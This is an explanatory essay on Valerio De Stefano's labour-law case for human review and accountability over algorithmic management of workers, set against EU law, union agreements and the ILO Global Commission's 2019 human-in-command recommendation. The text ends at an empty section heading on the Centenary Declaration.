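# Valerio De Stefano on human command of AI at work, and the ILO debates

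## Why De Stefano wants limits on algorithmic management

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign and monitor work and to evaluate, reward or discipline workers. Examples include a warehouse scanner that directs a picker to the next shelf and an app that cuts off a courier whose customer ratings fall too low. Valerio De Stefano, a labour lawyer at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, argues that people must review and answer for the decisions such software makes about workers, and that workers must be able to bargain over the systems. He uses the term human-in-command for the principle that people keep control of machines at all times, which at work means people make the final decisions affecting workers. An independent commission of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, recommended a human-in-command approach in January 2019. In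 June 2026 the ILO adopted a treaty on platform work, Convention No. 193, which includes some rules on automated decisions.

De Stefano studied law at Bocconi University in Milan and took his doctorate there in 2011. According to his Osgoode Hall Law School faculty page, *De Stefano, Valerio*, he worked as an ILO officer in Geneva from 2014 to 2017. He then held a research professorship at KU Leuven in Belgium until December 2021 and moved to Toronto in January 2022. *Negotiating the algorithm* (De Stefano, 2018), the fullest early statement of his position, dates from his time at Leuven and set out why labour law should govern management software. The ILO published it as a working paper, with a notice that publication did not mean it endorsed the paper's views.

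The signatories of the Treaty of Versailles created the ILO in 1919. Representatives of governments, employers and workers draw up its standards together, as the ILO's *Rules of the game* (2019) explains. Most of these standards are either Conventions or Recommendations. Once the International Labour Conference adopts a Convention, every member state must bring it before its own authorities, but it binds only the states that ratify it, according to *Summary description of ILO instruments*, a guide from the ILO's training centre (ITCILO). The same three groups negotiate Recommendations, which are never binding. A rule with broad support at the ILO can therefore have no effect in a given country for years.

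### What the software does, and how common it is

One example in the 2018 paper is Amazon's warehouses, where goods are shelved in apparently random order. Workers therefore depend on a device to find the next item, and the company can use the same device to measure their speed. Ride-hailing and delivery apps assign jobs by algorithm and include customers' ratings in each worker's score. A bad score can shut a worker out of the platform. De Stefano treats this as effectively a dismissal, and an easier one because the platform classes the worker as self-employed. Satellite tracking can also show whether riders are gathering in one place, which can help a company prevent a strike.

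Employers monitor office workers in the same way. Some issue "sociometric badges", wearable devices that log where people go and infer their mood from the pitch of their voices without recording the words. Crossover sold a tool for monitoring remote workers that combined keyboard activity, application use, screenshots and webcam photographs into a timecard every ten minutes.

These examples, many of them from press reports and vendors' websites, could not show how many firms worked this way. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) later provided better figures from a survey of managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, conducted for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The survey covered 15 tools for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. It sampled 6,047 managers, according to *Same Algorithm, Different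 Rights*, a legal blog post from Wolters Kluwer. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms had at least one of the tools, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan, according to the OECD's own summary. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more.

The figures are high partly because the definition is wide. A firm counts as an adopter if it uses even one tool, which need not involve AI and may only collect data on workers without processing it. Other surveys find much lower rates. EPRS (2025), a study from the European Parliament's research service, cites a Eurobarometer average of 51.3% and a 2024 survey of European enterprises in which only 14.5% of firms used algorithmic management. It warns that the surveys differ in their questions and respondents. For De Stefano's purposes, the breakdown by type of tool may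 matter more than the headline number. Across all six countries, only 14% of firms had software for sanctioning poor performance, while 23% had software for rewarding good performance. Scheduling and monitoring software is common, at least in Europe and the United States, but outside the United States only a minority of firms use software to sanction workers.

### Three powers that rest on law

De Stefano asked what the jobs left after automation would be like, while most writing on the subject in 2018 tried to estimate how many would disappear. He began with the employment contract, which gives an employer the power to assign tasks and issue orders, to monitor whether employees carry them out, and to punish careless work or disobedience. Lawyers call these powers managerial prerogatives. They are so central that courts in many countries use them to decide who counts as an employee. France's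 highest civil court, for instance, asks whether an employer can give orders, supervise their execution and penalise failure.

De Stefano accepts that businesses have good reasons to want the power to direct, supervise and discipline workers. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist largely because bargaining over every task on the open market costs too much. An employment contract removes most of that bargaining, because the worker consents once, on signing, and the employer can then exercise these powers within legal limits without asking again.

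De Stefano attributes this authority partly to bargaining strength, since the employer owns the machines and the worker needs the wage, and the rest to law, which reads duties of obedience and fidelity into the contract even where nobody wrote them down. Following the British labour lawyers Simon Deakin and Gillian Morris, he traces those duties to the master and servant acts of the nineteenth century and to earlier statutes, under which a servant could go to prison for "ill behaviour" or for refusing to work. Continental states similarly used the worker's passbook, which kept a worker from leaving for another job without the employer's consent. Over time, the milder duties of the modern contract replaced criminal penalties for breach.

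De Stefano's argument depends only on the claim that employers' authority has a legal basis now, not on the history of that authority. More money or a tighter labour market might cure the abuses of an authority that came solely from workers' need for money. But if the law confers the authority, the law has a responsibility to limit it. Drawing on the French scholar Alain Supiot, De Stefano holds that labour law has always both placed one person's physical and mental activity under another's command and restricted that command to keep it compatible with human dignity in a society of equals.

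Software enlarges all three powers. Wearable devices can give workers an order for each movement, whereas a foreman gave one for the whole morning. Employers monitored workers before they had machinery, and the historian David Landes found that they gathered workers into factories partly to watch them. But software can log every pause, keystroke and change of tone across a whole workforce, which no foreman could do. A score can lead to punishment with little involvement from a supervisor, and on platforms customers do much of the assessing through their ratings. With self-learning systems, the employer may set only a broad goal, such as higher productivity, while the software revises the criteria for measuring workers. De Stefano concludes that limits written for human supervisors must also apply to software. He was writing about what he called narrow AI, systems that perform a single task,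 but his reasoning does not depend on that restriction.

He also finds that the new tools reflect an old habit of treating workers like children. The head of the company behind InterGuard, a program that monitors staff on and off site, compared employees to teenagers who come home late without having done their homework. In 1884 the Supreme Court of Tennessee reasoned similarly when it let an employer dictate where his employees shopped, likening him to a father making rules for his children.

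An argument built on the employment contract covers only employees, but several of De Stefano's most striking examples concern platform workers, whom the companies class as self-employed. On paper, the platforms have no managerial prerogatives over these workers, but they still direct, monitor and punish them through the app. To extend protection to them, De Stefano relies on human rights instead of the contract.

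### Why a basic income would not replace labour law

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Several technology entrepreneurs had proposed it as an answer to mass unemployment from automation, and some of its free-market supporters expected it to replace other welfare schemes. De Stefano saw that it could also make employment regulation look unnecessary, because people with a secure income could afford to turn down bad job offers.

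De Stefano objects that a basic income would leave the employment contract as it is, though he takes no position on whether it is a good idea. Income support protects people "on the market", when they are looking for work or choosing between offers, while rules on discrimination, working hours and privacy protect them "on the job", when someone else has authority over them. A worker with a basic income would still have to obey the employer after signing the contract, and the employer could still track that worker's location and mood.

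This seems right but incomplete, since a defender of basic income can fairly reply that a person who can afford to leave is harder to mistreat. The strength of that reply depends on the harm. Being able to leave works reasonably well against a bullying supervisor. It does little for an applicant whom a hiring program has screened out, or for an employee who does not know that the employer is collecting the data, and it would do even less if most other employers in the sector had bought the same software.

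### Labour rights as human rights

De Stefano argues that labour rights belong among human rights because human rights exist in large part to restrain authority so that it respects human dignity, and employers hold authority that the legal system backs. He cites a European Court of Human Rights case, *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, to show what practical effect this classification can have.

Bogdan Bărbulescu was an engineer in charge of sales at a private company. The company had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer clients. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week and then called him in. He replied in writing that he had used the account only for work. The company produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his fiancée and others to his brother, and on 1 August it dismissed him for breaking its ban on personal use of company resources. The Romanian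 courts upheld the dismissal. In 2016 a first panel of the European Court of Human Rights found no violation by six votes to one. The Grand Chamber reversed that decision in September 2017 by eleven votes to six.

The European Court of Human Rights' press release on the judgment, *Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017), sets out the majority's reasons. An employer's rules cannot reduce private social life at work to zero, and the national courts had failed to protect it. They had not established whether Bărbulescu knew in advance that the company might read his messages, what specific reason justified the monitoring, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. They had also ignored that he received the most severe sanction available. When considering advance notice, the Court relied partly on a 1997 ILO code of practice on workers' personal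 data.

De Stefano reads the judgment as a general framework for workplaces in every country that has joined the European Convention on Human Rights. It does support his main point, because the company had a clear rule and the power to enforce it, and a human right still limited how it could do so. But the judgment permits proportionate monitoring, and a national court that had worked through the Court's questions might have upheld the same dismissal. The case also concerned managers reading a man's messages, with no algorithm making a decision. And the Court distinguished between reading the content of messages and recording only their flow. Much data-based management relies on the flow (who wrote to whom, when, and how often), so its vendors may find this test easier to meet than Bărbulescu's employer did.

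De Stefano sees two further uses for the human rights approach. First, it shows how much depends on protection against unfair dismissal. Where an employer may dismiss for any reason or none, as in much of the United States, a worker can hardly prove that monitoring data lay behind the decision, even if the data revealed something as private as a plan to become pregnant. People on temporary contracts are in a similar position, because the employer can decline to renew. Second, the approach can cover platform work, because human rights do not depend on an employment contract and so can protect self-employed couriers directed by an app. De Stefano counts collective bargaining among these rights and calls it an "enabling" one, since an organized workforce can enforce protections that a single worker would not dare to invoke.

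### Benefits he grants, and his doubts about neutrality

De Stefano does not want to ban the technology, and he writes that it should not be seen as necessarily negative. Wearable devices can detect stress and help prevent accidents. An accurate record of the working day can protect employees who have to prove they were diligent after something goes wrong. Monitoring may catch fraud or online harassment. Supporters of "people analytics", or personnel management based on large data sets, also hope to replace supervisors' prejudices with more objective measures.

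He doubts that last hope most. A program embodies someone's idea of a productive worker, and it may mark disabled people down for differing from the expected pattern if its designers did not have them in mind. Training data can carry old prejudices into new decisions. Self-learning systems make matters worse, because criteria that the software has revised by itself are harder to inspect. His 2018 argument was largely about risk, with little measurement behind it. The later OECD survey, which recorded the impressions of managers who use the tools on others, does not settle the question either. Managers in the United States commonly said that the tools reduced bias in decisions, while managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or a net increase.

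He also doubts that the software serves efficiency. Constant surveillance can cause stress and resistance, and output may fall. He cites a study of retail workers by Joan Williams and colleagues, which found that scheduling algorithms could produce poor results for the business itself because they matched shifts to expected demand and did not account for the hidden costs of unstable hours. On this view, limiting the software does not always harm the employer.

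### Where "human-in-command" comes from

De Stefano's argument that data is not neutral draws partly on an opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the European Union's institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other civil society groups. The Committee warned that a homogeneous group, mainly young white men, was developing AI and building their own cultural and gender assumptions into it. De Stefano also took the phrase "human in command" from this opinion and based his proposals on it.

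The Committee adopted the opinion on its own initiative on 31 May 2017 (EESC, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). It called for a human-in-command approach, in which AI is responsible, safe and useful, and "machines remain machines and people retain control ...". Catelijne Muller, the Workers' Group member who drafted the opinion, said in the EESC's press release on it, *Artificial Intelligence*, that under this approach people should also decide "if, when and how" to use AI and which tasks to hand over to it. Work was one of the opinion's eleven areas of concern, which also included warfare and superintelligence. The opinion called for workers to take part in developing the AI systems that are to complement their work, so that the systems are usable and leave workers enough autonomy, control and job satisfaction.

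De Stefano adopts both the definition and the demand. He needs both because the definition doesn't specify which people should be in command or to whom they answer. An employer whose managers fully control their software, and use it to time every visit to the toilet, would satisfy the definition. De Stefano argues that a human being must review any managerial decision that AI suggests and remain legally accountable for it together with the organization, and that the criteria for judging workers should be open to negotiation with them. Managers have since raised the concern about accountability too. In the OECD survey, 28% of those using the tools said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision went wrong, which was the problem they raised most often.

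## What human command requires in hiring, discipline and dismissal

The strictest rule in De Stefano's 2018 working paper requires prior human review, in which a person examines a proposed decision before it takes effect. Employers need this review before they act on a software decision to speed up work or intensify production, and before they impose any disciplinary measure based on data from monitoring devices or algorithms. Review on request is weaker because someone re-examines the decision only after it has been made and the worker asks, so a courier whose account is restored after two weeks has still lost two weeks' pay.

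Employers must tell workers the criteria an algorithm uses to evaluate them. De Stefano would let a self-learning system suggest changes to those criteria, but a person must make the final decision, and the employer must disclose the new criteria and negotiate over them.

The rule on accountability is broader, since it covers any managerial decision that AI suggests. It requires such decisions to be "subject to review by human beings", which is looser than the wording for discipline. Read literally, it covers every job that a delivery app assigns, and De Stefano does not specify whether someone must review each one in advance. Since that would be unworkable, it seems more sensible to require prior review for the decisions he singles out, on pace and discipline, and to let people challenge the rest afterwards.

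De Stefano expected technology to change faster than detailed legislation could, so he wanted a general law as the default and collective agreements to adapt it to each sector and workplace. The agreements could also settle who owns the data collected from workers, or even set up a joint or independent body to hold some of it.

### Why a robot could not take the blame

De Stefano insists on human accountability partly because of a 2016 draft report by Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament. The report suggested "electronic personality" for the most sophisticated robots, which would give them legal rights and obligations. Delvaux compared this to the legal personality of companies.

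De Stefano accepts that corporate personality has encouraged investment by separating owners' assets from those of the business. But it has also helped people escape liability, and a robot's owner could use electronic personality in the same way, leaving an injured worker with nobody to sue. He adds that legal rights tend to spread. Companies have gained protection for their property under the European Convention on Human Rights and, in the United States, even for religious exercise. Robots also share physical space with workers who are already under orders, and he fears that giving robots legal standing would lower those workers' standing.

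De Stefano's rule is that people must answer for any decision that directly affects workers, whatever legislatures decide about robots. The rule matters more today for ordinary software than for robots. In *Labour Law, Technology, and the Attack on the Rules-Based-Order*, a revised conference speech, De Stefano (2026) argues that an employer who uses software to set pay or impose discipline still makes those decisions.

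### Hiring

The 2018 paper warns of bias in hiring but contains no separate rule for reviewing hiring decisions. De Stefano's later work provides much of the detail, including *Algorithmic management and collective bargaining* (2021), a brief for the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI) written with Simon Taes of KU Leuven. It describes software that scans CVs and programs that analyse a candidate's face during an interview to judge, for example, how excited the person seems about a task. One bad score can do lasting damage, because the program may store it and reuse it when the person applies to another employer with the same software.

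In *AI and digital tools in workplace management and evaluation*, a study for the European Parliament, De Stefano and Wouters (2022) say that many of these tools remain untested. Under EU discrimination law, a claimant must first produce evidence that discrimination may have occurred, and only then must the employer disprove it. De Stefano and Wouters suggest requiring less initial evidence from the claimant when nobody has certified the system. In *Your Boss Is an Algorithm*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2022) similarly want technology tested for its social and political effects as well as its economic convenience.

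These remedies probably suit hiring better than reviewing each decision does, because a single vacancy can attract hundreds of applications and a rejected applicant seldom learns enough to ask for a review. Collective bargaining also has a weakness in hiring, since the union would be negotiating for people who do not yet work there, but it can still help. Article 88 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets collective agreements set rules for data used in recruitment, and De Stefano and Taes suggest that agreements could ban the most intrusive tools.

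### Discipline and dismissal

Prior human review makes most sense for discipline, because the relevant facts are often missing from the data. The ETUI brief cites an Italian court that found a food-delivery platform's algorithm discriminatory. The algorithm penalized couriers who missed booked shifts, without making allowances for medical emergencies or for strikes, which the Italian constitution protects. A person who had to approve each penalty could have asked the courier what happened.

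Someone reviewing a dismissal also needs to know what a score measures. De Stefano and Taes retell the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's account of a system, marketed in 2008, that searched company emails and messages for "idea generators". When the recession came, personnel managers started their layoffs with the employees who scored badly. The managers made the decisions, but they relied on a measure that O'Neil thought was probably inaccurate because it drew on so little data. Human review would have changed little unless someone had questioned the measure.

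De Stefano finds a model for such questioning in the law on mass redundancies. More than 60 countries require employers to inform and consult workers' representatives before collective dismissals. In a 1982 Recommendation, the ILO suggests consulting them even earlier, when an employer is only considering a new technology likely to eliminate jobs.

He thinks at-will dismissal undermines all of this. An employer who needs no reason to dismiss someone need not mention the score, so a reviewer has no stated ground to examine, and knowing the criteria does the worker little good. High court costs or weak remedies can have much the same effect in countries that do require a reason. Employers can also stop offering casual workers hours, and De Stefano expects these workers to put up with invasive monitoring for fear of this.

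### How EU law compares

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing when these have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but the person can then demand human intervention and contest the result. An employer can try to avoid the article by having a manager approve what the software proposes. This could be a large gap, since EPRS found that most current systems assist managers and do not fully automate decisions. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, by treating an automated credit score as a decision in itself where a lender draws strongly on it. A court could reason similarly about a score used for dismissal, though the case did not concern employment.

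The Platform Work Directive of 2024 comes closer to De Stefano's rules, and in one respect goes further. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Platforms must give the people who oversee their systems the training and authority to override those systems, and may not punish them for doing so. Workers can request a review of such decisions about their accounts, and the platform must reply within two weeks. The directive also bans platforms from collecting some kinds of data at all, including data on workers' emotional state and data meant to predict whether they will unionize.

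Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers only platform work. De Stefano wants courts to extend its influence by using it to interpret the GDPR's vaguer terms. He argues that a practice that is disproportionate for a courier can't be proportionate for a warehouse employee. The consistency is attractive, but a court could reply that legislators chose to protect platform workers specifically.

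De Stefano was much more critical of the EU's AI Act when the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. He and Taes welcomed its classification of systems for hiring, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring as "high-risk". They objected that the companies supplying these systems would assess their own compliance, that the text never specifically mentioned unions or employers' organizations, and that it did not explicitly provide for overseers to have specialized training and powers. Their main worry was that an EU regulation treating compliant systems as lawful might override stricter national rules, such as those in several member states that ban or severely limit technological monitoring of workers. De Stefano and Aloisi, in *Between risk mitigation and labour rights enforcement*, warned that the rush to regulate could let companies exploit differences between legal regimes,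 and called for a separate supranational instrument on technologies that manage people at work.

The final Act, adopted in 2024, met part of this criticism. Article 2 allows member states to keep or introduce laws that are more favourable to workers, and it also allows more favourable collective agreements. Employers must assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system. But they do not need the representatives' agreement, and suppliers still assess their own employment systems. In 2026 De Stefano still considered the right to information weak or vague. These high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

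### Whether reviewers really review

All these laws, like De Stefano's own rules, depend on a person being willing to disagree with the software. Although he relies heavily on human review, he admits in the revised conference speech that very few managers will ignore an expensive system's instruction to fire someone, and that they rarely speak up even when they suspect it is wrong.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green collected 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, and compared the duties they gave human overseers with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that the vast majority of this research suggests people cannot reliably perform those duties. He also argued that requiring oversight can do harm, because it gives false reassurance about bad systems and lets agencies and vendors shift blame to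 junior staff. He studied government use of algorithms but thought much of the analysis applied elsewhere.

More recent evidence suggests that the work itself is part of the problem. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors at a German university for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. Each tutor had to check at least five conversations a week. They found even this light load repetitive, and they could not tell whether their corrections made any difference. The researchers then added features that let tutors filter conversations and share them with colleagues. Tutors liked both features but remained unsure whether their work mattered. The study is small, involved no employment decisions and did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, so it can't show how often human review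 fails. But it gives a plausible reason why reviewers' attention might fade.

Faas and colleagues also draw on a distinction between overseeing a process and being a step in it, which bears on prior human review. Someone who must approve every output becomes a step in the process, and approval given as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

Suppose a warehouse manager has to review 300 automated warnings in an eight-hour day. Without breaks, that leaves 96 seconds for each, which is enough to read the score and glance at the log, but hardly enough to find the worker and ask whether the scanner had broken. If a fair review took ten minutes, the 300 warnings would need 50 hours. Yet the employer could truthfully report that a person had reviewed every warning before it took effect.

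Employers have a strong case for dropping the human reviewer when they assign jobs or draw up rotas, because delay is a serious problem there and mistakes are usually easy to correct. Automated decisions are faster, and software can treat two workers with the same record alike where a supervisor may have favourites. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants, although he also lists systems with high error rates in practice. The case is weak for dismissal, where a few days' delay does the employer little harm. Consistency can also be a fault. The Italian platform applied the same penalty to couriers whatever their reason for missing a shift.

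De Stefano's other rules partly answer the objection. Personal liability gives a manager a reason to review cases more carefully, but a manager with 96 seconds per case would mostly be taking the blame for the employer's staffing decisions. The organization's liability matters more because the organization sets the workload. The 2018 rules also lack the protection that the Platform Work Directive gives to reviewers who override the system. Disclosure helps by letting workers do some of the checking. A picker who knows that ten idle minutes trigger a warning can point out that the conveyor had stopped.

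Bargaining offers the best answer, because it can reduce the number of warnings. A union might negotiate a higher threshold for them, or a ban on using certain data for discipline. This is close to Green's remedy, under which a government agency must justify an algorithm in writing and win public approval before using it. De Stefano and Taes likewise want workers' representatives involved before an employer introduces a system. But Green would also require evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and De Stefano's rules would be stronger if they did too.

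### What unions have negotiated

De Stefano and Taes call collective bargaining the most suitable instrument for regulating these systems in *Algorithmic management and collective bargaining* (2022), a journal article with the same title as their brief. The best collection of evidence is *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025), an ILO working paper based on interviews, documents, news reports and earlier research.

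Some agreements contain rules much like De Stefano's. At Deutsche Telekom, managers may gather performance data only for groups of at least five employees, and may not use analytics to make automated decisions without human oversight. IBM Germany agreed in 2020 to sort AI uses by risk. The agreement prohibits automated decisions that immediately affect employees unless a human oversees them, and a council of employer and employee representatives reviews the AI's recommendations and corrects them where necessary. In the United States, the 2023 contract between UPS and the Teamsters union bars the company from disciplining drivers solely on the basis of GPS, vehicle data or forward-facing cameras. The word "solely" leaves the same gap as it does in the GDPR. But a union official told the researchers that micromanagement and discipline had declined.

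Winning disclosure can take years. IBM Japan introduced software in 2019 that assessed employees on 40 items for use in salary reviews. The union asked to see the factors, the company refused, and the union took the dispute to Tokyo's labour relations commission in 2020. IBM did not agree to disclose how it used the AI in salary reviews until 2024.

Hotel housekeepers in Las Vegas have used such information to bargain over an app that directed their work. In 2018 their union, which has more than 60,000 members, won the right to bargain over new technology at 34 casino resorts. One employer then introduced an app that set the order in which housekeepers cleaned rooms. The union asked for the app's data, and a member's son wrote a program that found hundreds of occasions when a housekeeper had cleaned more rooms than the contract allowed. A manager reviewing one assignment at a time would probably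 not have spotted this pattern. Housekeepers also mapped the zigzag routes the app had sent them on and showed the maps to its developers in a bargaining session. The resulting agreement restored much of the housekeepers' control over their work.

Bargaining has been less effective elsewhere. At a German logistics company, the works council, an elected body that represents employees, secured agreements that stopped management from using new software to cut jobs or raise performance targets. But workers had no continuing say in how the company introduced the software, which researchers attributed to management having better information. Works councils at an engineering firm and a food-delivery company also struggled to understand and monitor the algorithms, even though German law gives them unusually strong rights over workplace technology.

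A collection of this kind probably overrepresents successes, since there is little to study when a union never gets a meeting. Doellgast and colleagues conclude that bargaining works better where employers cannot easily avoid it, such as by outsourcing the jobs, and where workers have institutional support for a collective voice. Many of the workers most exposed to algorithmic discipline have neither advantage, so they depend heavily on the general law that De Stefano wanted as the default.

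## The ILO Global Commission's 2019 recommendation

A general law for workers without strong unions could start from an international standard. In January 2019 the Global Commission on the Future of Work, convened by the ILO, recommended something close to De Stefano's principle, although it had no power to set such a standard. The commission began its work in October 2017 at the invitation of Guy Ryder, then the ILO's Director-General, and met four times, the last in November 2018. Its chairs, President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and Prime Minister Stefan Löfven of Sweden, both had a background in trade unions. The other members included politicians, academics and the chief executive of the staffing company Adecco. Three members represented workers, according to the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC).

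The commission's members stressed in their report, *Work for a brighter future* (2019), that they were independent and solely responsible for its contents. The report was advice and bound no government or employer. The two chairs warned in the preface that some members might not agree with every proposal. The ILO was to pass the report to the International Labour Conference in June 2019, and the International Organisation of Employers called it a basis for starting the debate there, in *Launch of the Report of the ILO Global Commission* (2019). Such a commission can write more boldly than a conference because governments and employers' organizations do not have to accept each sentence, so its recommendations are weak evidence of what the ILO's members would agree to.

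### What the Global Commission proposed

The eighth of the report's ten recommendations concerns technology. Like De Stefano, the commission's members thought the debate had focused too much on how many jobs would be created or lost. They expected technology to free people from dirty and dangerous work, but warned that automation could also leave workers with less control and duller jobs. They thought the outcome would depend on how employers designed the work, so in the executive summary they call for workers and managers to negotiate that design. The main text uses softer language, referring to discussions about "job crafting", a term from management research for employees reshaping their own tasks. Employees can have such discussions and still have no way to refuse what their manager decides.

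The members endorsed a human-in-command approach to AI, under which "the final decisions affecting work are taken by human beings, not algorithms". They also wanted regulation of algorithmic management and of surveillance through sensors and wearable devices, to protect workers' dignity. According to VOA, Ramaphosa said at the launch that the twentieth century had established that labour is not a commodity, and that the twenty-first must ensure it is not a robot.

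The proposals on data are more concrete. Employers should tell workers about any monitoring, and there should be limits on collecting data that could lead to discrimination, such as union membership. Workers should be able to see their own data and give it to a representative or a regulator. That right would have helped the Las Vegas housekeepers, whose union had to ask the employer for the app's data.

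The members also called for regulation of "algorithmic accountability", but did not define the term or say who should be accountable to whom. Their one example of a faulty algorithm was job-matching software that repeats old prejudices. They ended by recommending only that governments, employers' organizations and unions "consider" new regulations.

The most ambitious proposal was an international governance system that would require digital labour platforms and their clients to respect minimum rights. Thorben Albrecht, a former German labour official who sat on the Global Commission, wrote in *A human-centred agenda for the future of work* (Social Europe) that he had introduced the idea. The system was modelled on the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, in effect a worldwide labour code for seafarers. Online work raises a similar difficulty because the client, platform and worker may be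 in three different countries.

An endnote narrows this proposal by limiting the discussion of platforms to crowdwork, meaning tasks that platforms distribute online. It excludes local work that an app assigns, on the ground that local law already governs it. The new system would therefore not cover the couriers and drivers in De Stefano's examples. The reasoning is doubtful, since a delivery platform may be subject to local labour law and still avoid most of it by classifying its couriers as self-employed. No such endnote limits the human-in-command principle, so it presumably covers these workers.

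### How the proposals compare with De Stefano's rules

| Issue | De Stefano (2018) | Global Commission (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | People review any managerial decision that AI suggests | People take the final decisions affecting work |
| Timing | Prior review for discipline and for a faster pace of work | Not specified |
| Liability | The reviewers and their organization stay legally accountable | Future regulation of "algorithmic accountability" |
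| Evaluation criteria | Employers disclose them and negotiate over changes | No specific rule |
| Workers' data | Collective agreements can settle who owns it | Workers can see it and pass it on |
| Bargaining | Collective agreements govern the algorithms themselves | Workers and managers negotiate job design; all workers have a general right to bargain collectively |

The Global Commission's principle appears to be the stronger of the two, because taking a decision is more than reviewing one. But it has the same difficulty as his rule on accountability, because "decisions affecting work" could include every delivery that an app assigns. The members did not say which decisions they meant, so a government that wanted to apply the principle would have to determine which ones it covers.

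The word "final" is also a problem because it allows both human review before a decision takes effect and review on request. Suppose an app suspends a courier on Monday and a manager confirms the suspension two weeks later. A human has taken the final decision, but the courier has lost two weeks' pay. De Stefano's rule on discipline would require the manager to look at the case before the suspension began.

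The members also did not say what powers the human decision-maker should have, or who should be liable for a bad decision. De Stefano set out a clear rule on liability in his 2018 paper. He said little about the decision-maker's powers, although he did call for substantial spending to train managers, personnel staff and trade unionists to deal with the technology.

The Global Commission's disclosure proposals are also weaker. A warehouse picker would learn that the scanner records idle time and could obtain the record, but would not necessarily learn that ten idle minutes trigger a warning. The union would have no specific right to negotiate over that threshold. The Commission's members strongly supported collective bargaining, for the self-employed as well as for employees, but in a separate recommendation that did not connect it to the criteria in the software.

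The Commission's report covered subjects from child care to corporate tax, and its passage on technology takes up about two pages, whereas De Stefano had a whole paper. Still, most of what would make human command enforceable is only in his version.

### An older ILO rule

The ILO had addressed automated decisions more than twenty years earlier, in its 1997 code of practice on workers' personal data, which the European Court of Human Rights later used in Bărbulescu's case. Under the code's *General principles*, decisions about workers should not be based "solely" on automated processing of their data, and data from electronic monitoring should not be the only factor in evaluating performance.

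These rules may be stricter than the human-in-command recommendation. If a manager dismisses someone after reading only a score, a human has taken the final decision, which satisfies the Global Commission's wording. But the decision arguably rested solely on automated processing, and so went against the code. An employer might answer that the manager's own judgement counts as a second basis. That answer is weaker against the rule on monitoring, which requires the evaluator to consider some other evidence about the worker's performance.

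The code is also more specific about surveillance. In *The International Labour Office code of practice on the protection of workers' personal data*, Roth (1998), a privacy lawyer at Otago University in New Zealand, noted that the code permits continuous monitoring only where health and safety or the protection of property requires it. If followed, this rule would prevent employers from timing warehouse pickers all day to raise their output. The code also counts job applicants as workers, which fills a gap in De Stefano's 2018 rules, and does not allow workers to waive their privacy rights.

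Like the 2019 report, the code is not binding. According to the ILO's commentary on the code's *Purpose*, employers and workers can adapt it to their own needs. But unlike the Global Commission's report, it was negotiated. In October 1996, twenty-four experts, eight each from governments, employers and workers, examined a draft. According to Roth, the employers' experts saw too little evidence of harm to workers and feared that the code would burden firms and make them less competitive. But they accepted that workers' privacy deserved proper protection, and the meeting adopted the text. Roth thought a binding treaty on the subject unlikely because the ILO was then concentrating on a few core standards.

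The Global Commission's passage on technology does not mention the code. That is a pity, because the Commission could have asked for a binding version of rules that employers' representatives had already accepted as voluntary.

### Whether De Stefano influenced the recommendation

The ILO published De Stefano's working paper the year before the Global Commission reported, and both texts use the phrase "human-in-command". The paper could have influenced the report, since De Stefano dated it 16 May 2018, six months before the Commission's members last met. The ILO's staff supplied the members with research and could have brought the paper to their attention. In the paper De Stefano thanks Janine Berg, an ILO economist, and the Global Commission cites a study of online platforms that she led.

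However, the members gave no source for the phrase, and their bibliography includes neither De Stefano's paper nor the European Economic and Social Committee's 2017 opinion, from which he took it. The missing citation proves little by itself, because the whole paragraph on human command has no notes. The members could have found the phrase in the opinion. They could also have met similar ideas through Philip Jennings, one of the workers' representatives, who led the union federation UNI Global Union until 2018. The federation issued proposals on ethical AI at work in 2017, which De Stefano praised in his paper.

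Neither De Stefano nor the ILO appears to have said publicly that the paper influenced the report. The two texts share a phrase that De Stefano had himself borrowed and a concern for dignity that was common in such writing, but the report leaves out his more distinctive ideas, such as prior review of discipline and personal liability for managers. A common source therefore seems at least as likely as direct influence.

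De Stefano responded five days after the launch in a blog post, *The Universal Labour Guarantee, a great birthday gift for the ILO Centenary* (2019), which does not mention his own paper. He counted the sections on technology among the most forward-looking in the report and welcomed the human-in-command approach. But the proposal he called the "most innovative and far-reaching" was the Universal Labour Guarantee, a set of protections for all workers whatever their contract or employment status. It would combine the ILO's fundamental rights, including collective bargaining, with an adequate living wage, limits on working hours, and safe and healthy workplaces.

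His preference makes sense given his earlier argument. Platform workers often have to prove in court that they are employees before they can claim basic protection, and the guarantee would spare them that. It would also secure their right to bargain. Couriers classed as self-employed can hardly negotiate over an algorithm without that right. De Stefano stressed that the guarantee should supplement employment law, not replace it. However, it contains no right to a human decision, so a state could adopt it in full and still allow automated deactivation, in which software closes a platform worker's account.

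### What the Centenary Declaration left out

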